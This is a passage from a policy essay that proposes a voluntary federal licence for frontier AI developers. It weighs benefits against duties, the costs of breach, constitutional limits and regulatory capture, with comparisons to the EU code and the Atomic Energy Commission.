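Many developers already had internal safety teams before the accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Four of the six signatories had also signed the safety chapter of the European code, which requires a similar structure. Companies that sign the chapter must assign responsibility for owning risks, supporting and monitoring their management, providing assurance and overseeing the whole process, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. The accord therefore asked little that was new of most executives at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, apart from the dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees.

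The accord was a bigger commitment for Meta and Nvidia, which had not signed the code. Meta may have signed the accord but not the code because of events in the 14 months between them, including the attack on Hugging Face, or because the accord has no rules on copyright. But the code also had a regulator behind it and the accord did not, a difference that is hard to ignore.

The code probably did not change the leading developers' conduct much either. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. The company had an obvious reason to emphasise the match. The Commission gained a written standard for checking the company's conduct, and the Act gives it the power to do so. The missing summaries of training data suggest that it needs that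 power, although companies have longer to comply for models they released before August 2025.

### One possible package

A licence could combine the benefits from the earlier sections with duties that officials can enforce. In one illustrative package, the licence lasts five years and a company must give a year's notice before surrendering it. Without the notice period, a company could do so the day before it broke the rules.

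| Benefit | Duty in return | When the benefit arrives | What the company loses on breach | When the benefit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the licensing authority can suspend the company's models, and a court can review its orders | Submit each frontier model 30 days before release and wait for approval | When the licence starts | Protection from orders by other agencies, if the authority revokes the licence | After five years |
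| Relief from state laws on frontier safety | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit | When the licence starts | Relief from the date of revocation | After five years |
| Negligence rules, while unlicensed developers face strict liability | Report serious incidents within 72 hours; carry insurance | When the authority approves each model | The milder rules for any model released without approval | After five years, except for harm that has already happened |
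| Staff vetting, liaison officers and advice on secure buildings | Reach the fourth of RAND's five security levels within two years | In stages, after inspections | All new help except urgent warnings | Each year, unless renewed |
| Federal land, with power a year earlier | Let officials test every model trained at the site | In four blocks of power, after inspections | Any remaining blocks, plus a repayment | With the lease, as does the testing duty |
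| Federal contracts | Give the public the same safeguards as the government | When the licence starts | New orders | With each contract |

The package leaves out loan guarantees and a government indemnity, because both would cost taxpayers money if a licensee got into trouble.

In the earlier illustration of the participation condition, the company needed $3 billion of benefits, provided it believed that a licence would protect it from other government orders. The first row of the table is meant to supply that protection. On the earlier assumptions, five years of relief from state laws would be worth about $750 million, the security help $1 billion and the milder liability rules $100 million. Suppose federal contracts add another $100 million in profit:

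$0.75 billion + $1 billion + $0.1 billion + $0.1 billion = $1.95 billion

These benefits fall about $1 billion short of what a developer would need to accept the licence. Getting power a year earlier would add $3.7 billion for a developer waiting for a grid connection, which would be enough to make it accept, but a developer that already had enough power would still refuse. Developers would need only $1 billion of benefits, however, if their American rivals were under the same rules. Congress could therefore provide that no licence takes effect until most frontier developers have applied, so that none has to go first.

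### A company that breaks the terms

Suppose a company accepts the package and receives its power a year early. Three years later it finishes the model that can attack water utilities. The authority asks for stronger safeguards, but a rival is about to release a similar model, so the company releases its own on 1 March without approval. It expects to make an extra $1 billion by doing so.

If the authority revokes the licence, the company loses two years of the benefits other than power:

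2/5 × $1.95 billion = $0.78 billion

The breach therefore leaves the company $220 million better off. The authority cannot withhold the largest benefit, early power, because the company has already received it, so the package needs a repayment clause. If the company had to return the value of the early power in proportion to the time left on its licence, it would owe another $1.48 billion, bringing the total cost of the breach to $2.26 billion. The CHIPS Act of 2022 contains a similar clause for chip makers, which may have to return their entire grant if they substantially expand production in China within ten years.

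A repayment that shrinks over time does little to deter violations in the last months of a licence, so the authority would also need a penalty that doesn't shrink, such as a fine of 3% of revenue ($1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion). More importantly, it could order the company to withdraw the model the same day. That order would come too late if the company had already published the model's weights, and only the fear of these penalties could have prevented the release.

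Revoking the licence would be excessive for a smaller breach, such as filing an incident report two days late. Federal administrative law normally gives a licensee written notice and a chance to correct the breach before an agency revokes its licence, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. Officials would also hesitate to revoke a licence if hospitals and banks depended on the company's models. Delaying the next block of power is a more believable threat because the company's existing customers would hardly notice.

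### A company that never applies

Another developer might ignore the package. It would have to comply with state laws, pay for its own security and give up federal contracts, but it could release a model whenever it liked. It could also take some of its licensed rivals' customers while those rivals waited for approval. Strict liability would deter it only up to the value of its assets.

The most serious weakness of any voluntary licence is that its benefits might attract the companies that least need supervision. A careful developer gives up little by accepting the licence, because it would have done much of the testing anyway, while a careless one would have to change more and so has more reason to refuse.

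The European code avoids this problem because the AI Act applies to everyone. Congress could do something similar by making the licence compulsory for every frontier developer three years after the first licences take effect. Licensed companies would then have a reason to defend the deadline, since repealing it would free their rivals from duties the licensed companies had already accepted. Until the deadline, the government would need an emergency power over unlicensed models, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act. Both measures would still need votes in Congress.

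### What a government can take back

The government can easily stop providing threat data, vetting and new contracts, although an agency might have to pay for work a contractor had already done. It can also end relief from state law, but only for the future. If California could not require a safety plan in 2029, it could hardly punish a company in 2031 for not having had one then. The company would also need time to prepare for the state rules it had been allowed to ignore.

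The government cannot take back secrets once it has shared them. It can cancel an engineer's clearance and prosecute her if she reveals what she knows, but she will still know how a foreign service attacks data centres. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission faced the same difficulty with companies that had read its reactor data, but it could at least take back their fuel. Officials have no comparable power over a company that has completed a data centre on private land. Even if they could close it, the company would keep the models it had already trained there.

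Officials should decide when to deliver each benefit by how easily they can withdraw it. They can provide contracts and threat warnings early because they can stop them later. They should hold back land, power and sensitive methods until a company has passed its inspections, and then release them in stages. The company will object that it cannot plan a $50 billion site around a benefit that might stop halfway. A reasonable compromise would be to define the inspections in advance and let a court decide quickly whether the company has passed.

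Companies also need protection from a government that later withdraws what it promised. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising the buyers favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and some of the buyers collapsed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. An AI developer would therefore prefer to have its benefits in a contract, while a government that wanted to stay free to change them would put them in a statute, which Congress could amend.

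Expiry dates are a gentler way to change the terms, but benefits and duties should expire together. Companies that have invested because of a benefit will lobby to keep it, as the extensions of the Price-Anderson Act showed. If the duties lapsed first, companies would have no reason to accept new ones. European officials have kept some freedom to change the terms by treating the code as temporary. Once the EU approves formal technical standards, following them will give a company a stronger legal presumption in its favour than the code does.

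### Constitutional limits on the conditions

An American government cannot always attach whatever conditions it likes to a benefit, even one it is free to refuse. It may face difficulty, for example, if it requires a company to hand over trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that required pesticide makers to submit test data and allowed officials to disclose some of it. The Court held that a company that submitted data knowing these terms had voluntarily exchanged it for permission to sell its product, so the government owed it no compensation.

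In 2015 the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisins. The Agriculture Department had required growers to hand over part of their crop, and argued that they had accepted this requirement by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins was not a special government benefit, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides.

A licensing authority would argue that a model able to attack water systems is more like a pesticide. That comparison seems to justify requiring test results and safety records. A demand for the weights, which may be the company's most valuable property, would be harder to defend, particularly if officials wanted to use the model for something other than checking its safety. The government could more easily defend asking for access in exchange for land or a contract, since no company has a right to either.

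Free speech law also limits the conditions a government can attach to benefits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use it to control what the groups said outside the programme. By the same reasoning, officials could probably insist on secure training at a federal site, but could not require licensees to endorse the administration's AI policy. A rule that every licensed model must give the public politically neutral answers would also be vulnerable to challenge. Conditions are legally safest when they closely fit the danger the licence is meant to reduce.

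### A regulator that also promotes the industry

According to Mazuzan and Walker, the Atomic Energy Commission had three main functions: regulating private reactors, encouraging companies to build them and making nuclear weapons. The U.S. Congress created the conflict between the first two in the 1954 Act, which required the agency both to encourage "widespread participation" in atomic energy and to protect public health and safety. A commissioner who refused a permit would therefore set back a programme he was also responsible for.

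This probably contributed to the Commission's approval of Detroit Edison's fast breeder reactor in 1956 despite its advisers' doubts. In 1961 the Commission gave its regulatory staff a separate director, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of everything. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the Commission's own experts testified that they doubted whether the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work. The hearings increased critics' distrust of the Commission.

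Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator still had some of its predecessor's promotional outlook.

The American government is now combining similar roles for AI. The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World", according to Crowell & Moring, but it also has to report on AI's dangers and follow up the accord. The Commerce Department both tests frontier models and promotes exports of American AI.

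The package does not require one agency to both provide the benefits and issue the licences, although combining these roles has advantages. The Atomic Energy Commission understood reactors because it had built them, and a separate regulator in 1954 would have had to borrow its engineers. An AI regulator could also learn a great deal from officials who work closely with developers. Even so, the Energy Department could lease the land and other agencies could buy the models, while an independent authority told them only whether a company's licence was in force. The authority's staff would then not be responsible for finishing a data centre on time. Departments with that responsibility would still put pressure on them, so the authority's budget and its power to refuse a licence should not depend on those departments.

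### Terms that suit the largest companies

Six large companies negotiated the accord, and an industry group will coordinate follow-up work. Smaller developers may later have to meet audit standards that their biggest competitors wrote. According to Baker Botts, Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". Private plaintiffs have also filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to "pace" AI development, and the accord's regular meetings could raise similar concerns.

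Audits and tests cost small companies proportionally more, but a revenue threshold can exempt them. Exempt companies would then have an advantage, because they could release models while their larger rivals waited for approval. The objection that licensing favours incumbents therefore applies less to the duties than to the benefits. Only a very large company can use a gigawatt of power, and a hospital may prefer an officially approved model to an exempt one.

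EU rules allow a developer whose models fall below the threshold for serious risks to sign up to the commitments for those above it. An American authority could likewise let small developers apply for a licence, and it could pay for their tests from public funds. Large licensees could still help to write the technical standards, since they know the most about frontier models, but the authority should publish the drafts and make the final decision itself.

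### Officials with a stake in their licensees

Even an independent authority belongs to a government that may lose money when it enforces the rules. Take the $10 billion guaranteed loan from the earlier example, on which the government would recover half if the developer defaulted. Suppose that suspending the developer's best model raises the chance of default from 20% to 40%. The suspension then costs taxpayers, on average:

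0.2 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $1 billion

The finance ministry would have good reason to argue for a milder penalty. A government that owned shares would face the same problem. Such ownership is now plausible, since the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025. Depending on a company's products can be just as awkward, as the Commerce Department found when it had to exempt some of Anthropic's partners from its June order.

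Supporters of such deals can reply that a stake also gives the government a reason to prevent accidents. A catastrophe could destroy the value of its shares or loans, so officials might inspect the company more closely than a regulator with no stake would. This argument is stronger for dangers that would ruin the company than for those that would mainly harm other people. A flaw that let criminals attack a few small towns might never threaten the company's ability to repay a government loan, but a long suspension of its licence would.

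Even without a bargain, the government depends on these companies for tax revenue and for the models it uses. It can limit this dependence more easily than eliminate it. The package contains no shares or guaranteed loans, and the government could require agencies to keep a second supplier ready for essential work. If a water agency could switch to another company's model within a week, the authority would find it much easier to suspend the first company's licence.
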